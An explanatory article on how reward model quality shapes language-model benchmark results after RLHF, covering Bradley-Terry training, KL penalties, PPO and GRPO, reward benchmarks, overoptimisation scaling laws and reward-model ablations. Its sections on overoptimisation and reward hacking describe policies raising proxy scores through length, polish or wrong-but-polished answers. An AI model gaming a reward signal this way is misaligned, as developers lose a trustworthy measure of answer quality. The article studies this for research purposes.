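# How reward model quality affects benchmark performance after RLHF

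## What is a reward model, and what does it mean for one to be better?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using judgements about which of several answers is best. It became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained this way in 2022, and most developers of large chat models have since used some form of it. Developers first use the judgements to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. They then train the language model itself, called the policy in this setting, to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

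A reward model imperfectly approximates the judgements of the people it learned from, so developers try to build better ones. Researchers have to measure how much a better reward model improves the policy's results on tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming or conversation. The answer also depends on what "better" means, and researchers use the word in at least four ways.

### From example answers to a trained policy

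*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was trained, and most later work follows the same sequence. The researchers began with GPT-3, which had only learned to continue text. They trained it on about 13,000 prompts with example answers written by contractors, which taught it to respond to a request instead of continuing it. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning, and the resulting SFT model is the usual starting point for the later stages.

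Labellers then produced the preference data by ranking between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a chosen answer and a rejected one. Language models now often do the labelling, so the "human" in RLHF has become a loose description. For *RewardBench 2* (2025), Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues trained some of their reward models on 270,000 pairs labelled by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

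The reward model is usually built from a language model too. Developers replace the final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that outputs a single number for the whole prompt and answer. The reward model can be smaller or larger than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) even for a policy of 175 billion. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used a 72-billion-parameter reward model for policies of 8 and 14 billion.

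To turn preferences into numbers, developers rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B to the same prompt have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the Bradley-Terry model puts the probability that a judge prefers A at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Scores of 1.2 and 0.2, for example, imply a 73% chance that the judge prefers the first answer. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average over all pairs of

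$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

The loss on that pair is 0.31 if the labeller chose the answer that scored 1.2, and 1.31 if the labeller chose the other one. The larger loss produces a larger correction to the reward model.

Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the formula uses only the gap between scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%. A single score therefore has no meaning on its own, and the raw scores of two different reward models can't be meaningfully compared. The gap measures how lopsided the labellers' vote would be. It doesn't directly measure how much better an answer is, because labellers may agree almost unanimously on a trivial improvement.

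Reinforcement learning can now start, and it needs prompts but no further labels. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. In Nemotron-Cascade, this loop ran for about 800 steps, with 128 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. A reward model trained on 82,000 preference pairs therefore scored roughly 800,000 answers.

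Left to chase the score alone, a policy can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting point. In the form that Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, give, the training goal is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[\, r(x, y) \,\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

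Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the policy $\pi$'s answer to it, $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. The last term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the policy's own answers. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy is 20 times as likely as the SFT model to give a certain answer, the logarithm is about 3, so at $\beta = 0.05$, the value Malik and colleagues used, that answer needs an extra 0.15 in score to offset the penalty. The penalty is no longer universal. Lambert notes that many recipes for training models to reason omit it, and Wang and colleagues also dropped it from their RLHF stage.

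Two algorithms are used for most of this training. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains an extra network to predict the score from the text so far, then makes each token (a word or part of one) more likely if the result beats the prediction and less likely if it falls short. It also limits how far any one update can go. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which does not use the extra network. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely.

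A reward model is also useful without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Researchers like to test reward models this way because it takes little compute, since they can reuse one batch of answers for any number of reward models. Malik and colleagues generated 16 answers per prompt once and used 113 reward models to pick from them.

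### Scalar and generative reward models

The reward models described so far are scalar, meaning that they take in text and output one number. A generative reward model writes out a judgment before giving its verdict. It can be a general-purpose language model with suitable instructions, or one trained to judge. Lambert reproduces a typical set of instructions from the chat test MT-Bench. The judge receives a question and two answers, writes a short explanation, and then chooses A, B or a tie. With other instructions, the judge rates one answer at a time, and this rating is easier to use as a reward.

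Writing before judging takes more computation per answer, but it lets the judge work through the problem first, which should help most where an answer is right or wrong. The results of Malik and colleagues fit that expectation. On the mathematics items in their test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a generative judge, scored 89.8, while Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, scored 77.6. The Skywork model still had the best overall score on the test, 84.1, compared with 79.5 for Gemini.

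### Four senses of "better"

A "better" reward model most often means a more accurate one. Accuracy is how often the model gives the higher score to the answer that people or a stronger model have already judged better. The pairs of answers must be held out, meaning absent from the reward model's training data. Accuracy is limited because people disagree about which answer is better. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on preferences from most of these labellers predicted the same labellers' preferences with 72.4% accuracy, and the preferences of labellers left out of training with 69.6% accuracy.

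A paper may also call a reward model better because it is larger or was trained on better data. Size and data describe how the model was built, but improving them often makes it more accurate. When Wang and colleagues trained reward models of four sizes from one model family, accuracy on the RewardBench test rose from 92.0% at 7 billion parameters to 95.2% at 72 billion. But the gains from size and data don't necessarily add up. Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model that scored 61.0 on RewardBench with a single preference dataset and 79.8 with a mixture of six. A 70-billion-parameter model scored 73.6 with the single dataset and 73.9 with the mixture, which is lower than the smaller model's score with the same mixture.

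The remaining sense is usefulness as a training signal, the only sense defined by the resulting policy. One reward model is better than another in this sense if training against it produces a better policy, with everything else the same. Measuring this requires a full reinforcement learning run for each reward model, followed by tests of each policy, and the result is specific to that combination of starting model, prompts, algorithm and tests. Such runs are expensive, so most comparisons of reward models use only accuracy, although Malik and colleagues warn that the top scorer on their benchmark will not necessarily produce a good policy.

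### How reward model benchmarks work

RewardBench (2024) was the first widely used test of this kind. Each item is a prompt with one chosen and one rejected answer, and the reward model passes if it scores the chosen answer higher. Random scoring would pass half the time, so 50% is chance level.

Its successor, RewardBench 2, is harder. Most of its items have four answers, and the reward model must score the one correct answer highest, so random guessing would score 25% on them. In one item, the question is what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The correct answer calls it acute and scalene. The three wrong answers call it obtuse, and two justify this by claiming that 80° is greater than 90°. Models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench, so scores on the two tests aren't directly comparable. A score of 70% is 20 points above guessing on the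 original and 45 points above guessing on most of RewardBench 2.

The 1,865 prompts of RewardBench 2 cover six domains:

- factuality
- precise instruction following (such as "answer without the letter u")
- mathematics
- safety
- focus, meaning whether an answer stays on the question
- ties

Unlike the other domains, the ties domain uses prompts with many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The score depends partly on whether every correct answer outranks every wrong one, and partly on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. The spread matters because a reward model that strongly favours "red" over "green" would train a policy to prefer some correct answers arbitrarily. The final score is a plain average of the six domain scores, so the 102 ties prompts count as much as the 495 focus prompts, and two reward models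 with the same final score can have quite different strengths.

### Tests of the policy

Tests of the policy after RLHF are known as downstream benchmarks, and they differ in what decides the mark.

The simplest benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of knowledge. The best known, MMLU, covers 57 subjects at school, university and professional level, with four options per question. A physics question might be how many times longer a planet's orbital period becomes if its distance from the sun quadruples, with 2, 4, 8 and 16 as the options. The answer is 8, and a policy that guesses at random has a one-in-four chance of getting it right.

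In mathematics, the policy usually has to produce the answer unaided. AIME, an American competition for strong school students, suits automatic grading because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. One problem in its style is to find the remainder when $7^{2026}$ is divided by 1000. A program checks only whether the policy's final number matches the correct answer, 649. Since a policy's answers vary between attempts and a year's AIME has only 30 problems, researchers often sample many answers to each problem and average the scores. They write this as avg@k, where k is the number of answers per problem. Wang and colleagues used avg@64 for AIME.

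Code benchmarks such as LiveCodeBench, which collects problems from programming contests, run the code the policy writes. The task might be to write a program that returns the length of the longest rising stretch in a list of numbers. The grader runs the program on several lists and checks each output. For the list 3, 4, 5, 1, 2, the program should return 3. One failed case normally fails the whole problem, even if the code is well written.

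IFEval applies the same kind of mechanical check to instructions. For example, a prompt might ask the policy to explain how a canal lock works in exactly three paragraphs without using a comma. A short script then counts the paragraphs and commas. It doesn't check the quality of the explanation, so a response can pass even if the explanation is muddled, and a single comma is enough to fail an excellent one.

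Benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and WildBench use another language model as the judge, because no script can grade answers to open-ended prompts such as "Help me write to my landlord about the damp without starting a fight." On Arena-Hard, the judge compares the policy's answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and the policy's score is essentially its win rate. A generative reward model uses the same technique during training, and the judge can share its weaknesses. Judges tend to favour answers because of their length or the order in which they appear, so the MT-Bench instructions tell the judge to disregard both. A judge-scored benchmark therefore measures something close to what the reward model learned to predict, unlike AIME or LiveCodeBench, where scores don't depend on anyone's preferences.

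## How can a preference score raise or lower a result on a maths or coding test?

A preference score can change an AIME result only indirectly, by changing what the policy tends to write. Reinforcement learning trains the policy only on answers it has generated itself, so RLHF mostly changes which of the policy's existing abilities show up in a typical answer. The test score rises if the answers the reward model scores highly are also correct, and it can fall if they are not.

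### Four answers and two reward models

Suppose a policy writes four answers to a maths problem, two correct and two wrong, and two reward models each score all four. GRPO turns each score into an advantage, which is positive for answers it will make more likely and negative for those it will make less likely. *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the 2025 report on DeepSeek's large open model, describes the same step with scores from a set of reward models. In this example, both reward models' scores have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.79.

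| Answer | Score from A | Advantage under A | Score from B | Advantage under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, clearly explained | 2.0 | +1.26 | 1.5 | +0.63 |
| Correct, terse | 1.5 | +0.63 | 0.5 | −0.63 |
| Wrong, long and polished | 0.5 | −0.63 | 2.0 | +1.26 |
| Wrong, short | 0.0 | −1.26 | 0.0 | −1.26 |

Reward model A ranks both correct answers above both wrong ones, and the advantages of the correct answers add up to about +1.9. Reward model B overrates length and polish, and gives its highest score to a wrong answer. The advantages of its two correct answers add up to zero, so there is no net push towards correct answers.

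Suppose the policy can write only these four answers, each with a probability of 25%, and one update multiplies each probability by $e^{\text{advantage}/2}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. With reward model A, the chance of a correct answer rises from 50% to 72%. With B, it falls to 47%, because the probability of the polished wrong answer rises from 25% to 42%. Real updates are far smaller. A very small update under B leaves the chance of a correct answer practically unchanged, but each update makes the polished wrong answer more likely, and the loss in accuracy grows.

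Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify small differences in score. If all four answers are correct and the reward model scores them 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03, the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Trivial differences in style then push the policy as strongly as the difference between right and wrong did under reward model A. A program that only checks the final answer would give all four the same mark, and the policy would learn nothing from the group. Wang and colleagues filter out most such problems in their later maths training, which uses a checker of this kind.

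### Existing abilities and new ones

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards provides the closest measurements of what this kind of training adds. It uses a program that checks each answer against a known solution instead of a preference score, but the updates work the same way.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, took 29 school maths problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model's single attempts at these problems succeeded 23.5% of the time, and when given 64 attempts at each, it solved all 29 at least once. Training had therefore made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Du and colleagues also cite evidence that even spurious rewards can raise accuracy by bringing out abilities from pretraining.

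*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines where in an answer the gain from reinforcement learning arises. The training had raised a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. The researchers let the original model write, and substituted the trained model's next token only where the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions changed about 4% of tokens and improved the rest of the answer enough to recover 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% on its own.

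Answers the original model can already produce may still be hard to get without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) matched GRPO on some tests just by sampling from the original model in a way that favours its likelier answers. But when Zhang and colleagues tried the method on AIME, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer, they found no consistent gain.

Some researchers also dispute that reinforcement learning only selects among abilities a model already has. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were not appreciably active early in training but became significant by the end. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can combine sub-tasks it already solves into solutions it couldn't reach before. Du and colleagues themselves found that 2,000 further training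 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when they ignored formatting. Ordinary RLHF still seems to work mostly by selection, because these signs of new ability come from training against an exact checker, which gives a cleaner signal than a preference score.

New facts are harder to teach, because a policy can try another line of algebra but can't reason its way to a date it never learned. If it gives the right date once in 1,000 answers, a set of eight answers will include that date less than 1% of the time, and the reward model must then recognise it. Even when this works, the policy learns only that date, while MMLU asks thousands of other questions. Ivison and colleagues trained policies on 14 preference datasets and found that their factuality scores stayed within one point of one another. (Those runs used DPO, which trains the policy directly on preference pairs without a separate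 reward model.) New knowledge has to come from outside, such as from a stronger model's answers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes research in which training on such answers widened the range of problems a model could solve.

### Routes from the reward to a benchmark score

A preference score affects a maths or coding result most directly when it reflects whether answers are correct, as with reward model A. Such a score can change the result on any automatically graded benchmark where the policy is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, including AIME, LiveCodeBench and the MMLU questions it answers inconsistently. But a reward model judges mathematics less reliably than a program with the answer key, so Wang and colleagues removed prompts about mathematics and competitive programming from their RLHF stage. In early experiments, leaving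 the maths prompts in had lowered the AIME 2025 result by 2%, as one would expect from a reward model closer to B than to A.

A reward model can also raise maths scores without recognising correct answers, provided it favours answers that show their working. Ivison and colleagues noticed that policies trained with PPO were far more likely than those trained with DPO to reason step by step on maths problems, even without worked examples in the prompt. They suggest that this may explain the PPO policies' better reasoning scores. Showing working helps with maths and other multi-step problems, but hardly at all with plain recall. Longer answers alone are not enough. Zhang and colleagues inserted reflective words such as "Wait" by fixed rules, and none of the rules reproduced the benefit of the trained model's later choices.

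Many current policies already write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and these policies can score higher by writing less. Benchmarks limit the length of an answer, and a policy that reaches the limit before finishing gets no marks. Wang and colleagues report that small and medium-sized models, before any reinforcement learning, left 15–20% of their AIME answers unfinished at a limit of 32,000 tokens. If a policy leaves 15% of its answers unfinished, and half of those would have been correct, finishing them all would add 7.5 percentage points to its score without any improvement in its mathematics.

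The RLHF stage in Nemotron-Cascade discouraged unfinished reasoning, largely as a side effect of its design. The researchers capped responses at 12,000 tokens and normally showed the reward model only the final answer, without the reasoning. If the reasoning never ended, the reward model received the whole unfinished text. It had not been trained on such texts and typically gave them low scores. The policies became less repetitive and less wordy, and their maths and coding results rose although the RLHF prompts covered neither subject. The same effect can raise scores on any test that combines long reasoning with a length limit, chiefly AIME and LiveCodeBench. The potential gain is smaller when the limit is more generous.

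A finished answer must also be in a form that the grading program can read. Du and colleagues graded a small Qwen model both strictly, requiring the correct answer in the prescribed wrapper, and leniently, ignoring the wrapper. A short period of reinforcement learning raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5% and use of the wrapper from 9.2% to 53.3%. Lenient accuracy changed much less, so most of the apparent gain in mathematical ability came from the model using the wrapper more often. RLHF can instead lower strict accuracy if the reward model scores chatty endings above a bare final number.

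Style matters most on judge-scored benchmarks. A longer explanation with neat headings may raise the score on Arena-Hard or WildBench, but it makes no difference on AIME. It can lower the score on IFEval, because a reward model that scores full explanations highly tends to train a policy to exceed limits such as 50 words. Wang and colleagues give this conflict as one reason their IFEval results fell after RLHF.

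The last route is drift, which can affect any benchmark. Each update changes weights that the policy also uses for other tasks, and the reward doesn't protect skills it doesn't measure. In Nemotron-Cascade, the reward model normally wasn't given the reasoning, so a policy could start mixing languages there without lowering its reward. Nemotron-Cascade had to add a rule that if an English prompt produced any non-English tokens, the answer's reward was the lowest score in the batch minus 10.

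In bad cases, training collapses as the policy drifts. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model less sycophantic with GRPO. In the first version, the reward rose for a while, then training collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point and its answers shrank until they contained almost nothing useful. Setting a minimum answer length stabilised training.

### Overoptimisation

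Drift also makes the reward model's scores less trustworthy, because the reward model usually learns from answers that the SFT model wrote, or answers much like them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the KL penalty keeps the policy close to that training data. Overoptimisation means training past the point where a higher score still means a better answer. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert considers overoptimisation unavoidable when the reward is a learned model.

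The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgements at every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

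Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{BoN}} - \beta_{\text{BoN}}\, d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the average gain in gold score over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. The distance $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$:

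$$d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the early gains, and $\beta$ sets how quickly further distance erodes them. Both depend on the reward model and on the method, BoN for best-of-N and RL for reinforcement learning. The logarithm is the natural one. For best-of-N, no measurement of KL is necessary, because it follows from the number of answers:

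$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Choosing the best of 16 answers gives a KL of about 1.8. It takes 60,000 answers to reach 10.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. For reinforcement learning, it is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gain is $\beta$ times that distance. The predicted gain falls to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-N and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. Beyond that, the policy is predicted to be worse than with no optimisation.

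Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, so their peaks were higher and further out. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every size of reward model. As an invented example, if $\alpha$ is 1 and a larger reward model lowers $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from a KL of about 7 to about 20, and the best achievable gain rises from 1.36 to 1.79. A better reward model therefore keeps training useful for longer, as well as giving a better signal at each step. A comparison that stops every run at the same point may miss part of this advantage.

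Gao and colleagues distinguish two causes of the shortfall. One is plain noise. If a proxy score equals true quality plus independent random error, both normally distributed, then selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors. The share of any gain in score that is real equals

$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}}$$

If the variance of the reward model's error is one third of the variance of quality, 75% of the gain in score is a real gain in quality. This kind of noise shrinks the benefit but cannot reverse it, so the eventual fall must have another cause. The researchers attribute it mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

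*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) starts from a formal version of the same idea, for reinforcement learning in general. A proxy reward can correlate well with the true reward across the starting policy's behaviour and still differ from it by any amount on behaviour that policy never produces.

One prompt in the 2022 experiment was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, a proxy with only 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100 answers, which still included the correct one, the proxy scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top answer was about potholes, and the gold score was back up to 0.55. Scores on single questions are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in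 averages over many prompts.

A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance from the initial policy. It had the same effect as stopping training earlier, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a KL value that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

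The numbers are dated because they come from GPT-3 models and from proxies that are tiny by current standards. The vertical axis also shows a preference score, not a benchmark result. Shorter answers could keep raising a policy's AIME result after its gold score had peaked, or its IFEval result could start falling long before that peak.

### Newer tests of the curves

Later work has found the same rise and fall, though mostly in simplified settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. With GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score, the formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve. *APLOT* (2025) tested reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B against a gold model of 27 billion parameters. With several standard training methods,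 the gold score levelled off or fell once KL passed 2, equivalent to choosing the best of about 19 answers. With the paper's own method, the gold score kept rising across the whole range, so an early peak is not inevitable at this size.

During actual reinforcement learning, a developer has a proxy score but no gold score. One of the methods tested in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) held the proxy score near a chosen level, but the gold score kept changing. The proxy score alone may therefore not show that overoptimisation has begun, so it is worth running downstream benchmarks during training as well as at the end.

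Gao and colleagues never found a tidy rule for the effect of more preference data, except that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the policy may use, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

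$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

While $K$ is smaller than $\log M$, the gain rises with the square root of KL, as in the early part of the 2022 curves. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further optimisation adds risk but extracts no further gain from the data.

The researchers tested the data half of the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, accounted for 95–99% of the variation in the peak gold score, even when about a third of the labels were flipped at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, so it is more certain that the growth is slow than that it follows this exact curve. If the rule holds, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000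 comparisons, raises the peak gold score by only about 40%.

These tests used best-of-N with up to 8,192 answers and a calculation that approximates ideal KL-penalised training. Aouad and colleagues leave training real policies to future work. If the rule also holds for those policies, collecting ten times as many comparisons would allow only about 2.3 more units of KL before the reward model stops being a useful guide.

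## What happens when only the reward model is changed?

The most direct way to measure what a reward model contributes is to repeat RLHF with different reward models and keep everything else the same. *EnGRICH* (2026), a paper on generative reward models, uses a strict version of this design. It trains four copies of the same policy for 100 GRPO steps, each with a different frozen reward model. The prompts, the settings and the amount of text the policy may generate are identical, and the evaluators that score the finished policies are not used in training.

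Few groups have changed only the reward model and also reported ordinary tests of maths, code and knowledge. Most of those groups found that a larger reward model trained on the same preferences usually raises the policy's average over many benchmarks by a point or less. Scores on single benchmarks can change much more, and sometimes they fall.

### Four reward models for Tülu 2

Ivison and colleagues ran an early and unusually thorough experiment in 2024. Their policy was Tülu 2 13B, a version of Meta's Llama 2 fine-tuned on example answers and weak by current standards. They trained four reward models with 13 or 70 billion parameters, one of each size on each of two preference datasets. The first dataset was UltraFeedback, with about 61,000 pairs, and the second combined UltraFeedback with five others, for about 260,000 pairs. They then used PPO to train the policy against each reward model,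 always on the UltraFeedback prompts.

Before training any policy, the researchers tested the reward models on RewardBench and with best-of-N sampling. For best-of-N, the SFT model generated 16 answers to each question, and all four reward models selected from the same answers. After PPO, they tested the policies on 11 benchmarks in six categories: factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. Each category counts equally in the final average.

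| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 gain | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | +7.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | +9.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, and AlpacaEval 2 reports a win rate scored by a judge. The SFT model scored 46.0 on GSM8K and averaged 56.8 overall, so every reward model helped. But the choice of reward model hardly seemed to matter. The four averages lie within 1.2 points of one another, and the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average.

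Only the 70B UltraFeedback reward model gave a higher average than the smallest reward model, by 0.6 points. GSM8K rose by five points, and because it makes up half of the reasoning category and a twelfth of the average, that rise accounts for about 0.4 of the 0.6. Coding and factuality fell slightly. The reasoning category rose by only 1.9 points, which implies that its other test, BIG-Bench Hard, fell by about a point. Even the 0.6-point gain is doubtful, because repeating a run may shift the average by nearly as much as changing the reward model. The same set-up that scored 62.2 here averaged 61.7 in the paper's separate test of batch sizes.

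With the 70B reward model, training on the mixture instead of UltraFeedback lowered the policy's GSM8K score after PPO from 58.0 to 51.5. This wasn't because the mixture made the reward model worse at picking out correct GSM8K answers. In the best-of-16 test, the two reward models were equally good at this, raising the score from 46.0 to 67.0 with UltraFeedback and 67.5 with the mixture. The PPO prompts were general requests, so the policy's maths improved mainly as a side effect of what the reward model scored highly on other tasks, where the two reward models may have differed more. The mixture did raise AlpacaEval 2 by 4.9 points at this size.

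Some of the improvement on RewardBench was also in safety, where the policy had little room to improve. The mixture raised the 13B reward model's score on the safety items from 52.2 to 85.9, but the SFT model already scored 91.8 on the safety tests used to evaluate the policy. The researchers also suspect that noisy data from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange hurt the 70B reward model more than the 13B one, because a larger model has more capacity to fit the noise.

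One setting, the KL penalty, changed along with the reward model. It was 0.0325 in the 70B runs and 0.05 in the 13B runs, because pilot experiments showed that the larger reward models worked better with a weaker penalty. With the 13B UltraFeedback model, the policy's average dropped sharply as the penalty shrank. Choosing a penalty to suit each reward model is reasonable, but it means that differences in the results may not be due to the reward model alone.

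### Different prompts, a newer policy and longer training

For maths, the prompts mattered more than the reward model did. When Ivison and colleagues trained on questions from GSM8K's own training set, using only the reward model's scores and no answer key, both 70B reward models produced large gains, and the best policy rose from 46% to 62%. The 13B UltraFeedback model gave worse results with these prompts than with a sample of UltraFeedback prompts of the same size, probably because it had not learned to score answers to questions so unlike its training data. The 13B mixture model and the 70B UltraFeedback model also had trouble with a wider collection of maths prompts from other sources.

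This suggests that a stronger reward model helps most when the training prompts require the skill that the benchmark tests. However, adding such prompts may not improve a general-purpose policy. When the researchers used a blend of UltraFeedback, maths and coding prompts, the overall average fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with all four reward models. With the 70B UltraFeedback reward model, even the GSM8K score fell, from 58.0 to 56.5.

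They then repeated the main comparison with Llama 3 8B, a newer base model. The average score was 65.8 with a 70B reward model trained on UltraFeedback and 64.9 with an 8B one. Reasoning rose from 57.0 to 60.8 and truthfulness from 69.6 to 72.8, while coding and factuality each fell by about a point. As before, the overall gain was small and reasoning improved most. But when the researchers kept the 70B reward model and switched to the blended prompts, reasoning fell to 40.6 and the average to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3. This 6.9-point drop in the average was more than seven times the gain from the larger reward model.

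All these scores also depend on when training stops. Ivison and colleagues normally made one pass through the prompts, or roughly 950 steps. In one experiment they let their best Tülu 2 run continue for three passes:

- AlpacaEval 2 kept improving throughout.
- IFEval was best after about 500 steps and then declined.
- GSM8K peaked at the end of the first pass.
- MMLU barely moved.

No single stopping point suits all four tests. Weakening the KL penalty, like training for longer, raised AlpacaEval 2 scores and lowered GSM8K scores. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4 both supplying the preferences used to train the reward models and judging AlpacaEval, so a policy that optimizes the reward more strongly gets better at producing answers GPT-4 rates highly. They warn against relying on judge-scored benchmarks alone. The warning applies equally to comparisons of reward models, because tests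 at step 500 and step 2,500 could favour different ones.

### From 7 to 72 billion parameters

Tülu 2 answered briefly and had no training in long reasoning. For Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues tried different reward models on a policy closer to current practice, AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B, which Nvidia had already trained with reinforcement learning on maths and code. The reward models were the four sizes mentioned earlier, all built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and trained on the same preference data. Their full RewardBench scores were:

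| Reward model size | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| 7B | 91.98 |
| 14B | 93.22 |
| 32B | 93.56 |
| 72B | 95.15 |

The whole range is only about three points, but the 72B model makes 40% fewer mistakes than the 7B one.

On Arena-Hard, the researchers reported results with and without style control, a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting. The policy trained with the 72B reward model had the highest style-controlled score. The policy trained with the 7B model scored much higher without style control than with it because, as the training curves show, it had raised its reward by writing longer answers. Answer length stayed much steadier with the 72B model. Wang and colleagues had noticed the same weakness when testing the reward models themselves, since the smaller ones gave more weight to an answer's style than to its overall quality.

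The policy trained with the 72B reward model also scored about three points higher on the AIME 2025 maths benchmark than the one trained with the 7B model, a difference of roughly one problem out of 30. Code scores were within one point of one another across the reward models. Because the RLHF prompts contained no maths, the AIME gain can't come from better marking of maths answers. One possible cause is that the drift towards longer answers under the 7B reward model also made the policy's reasoning less efficient.

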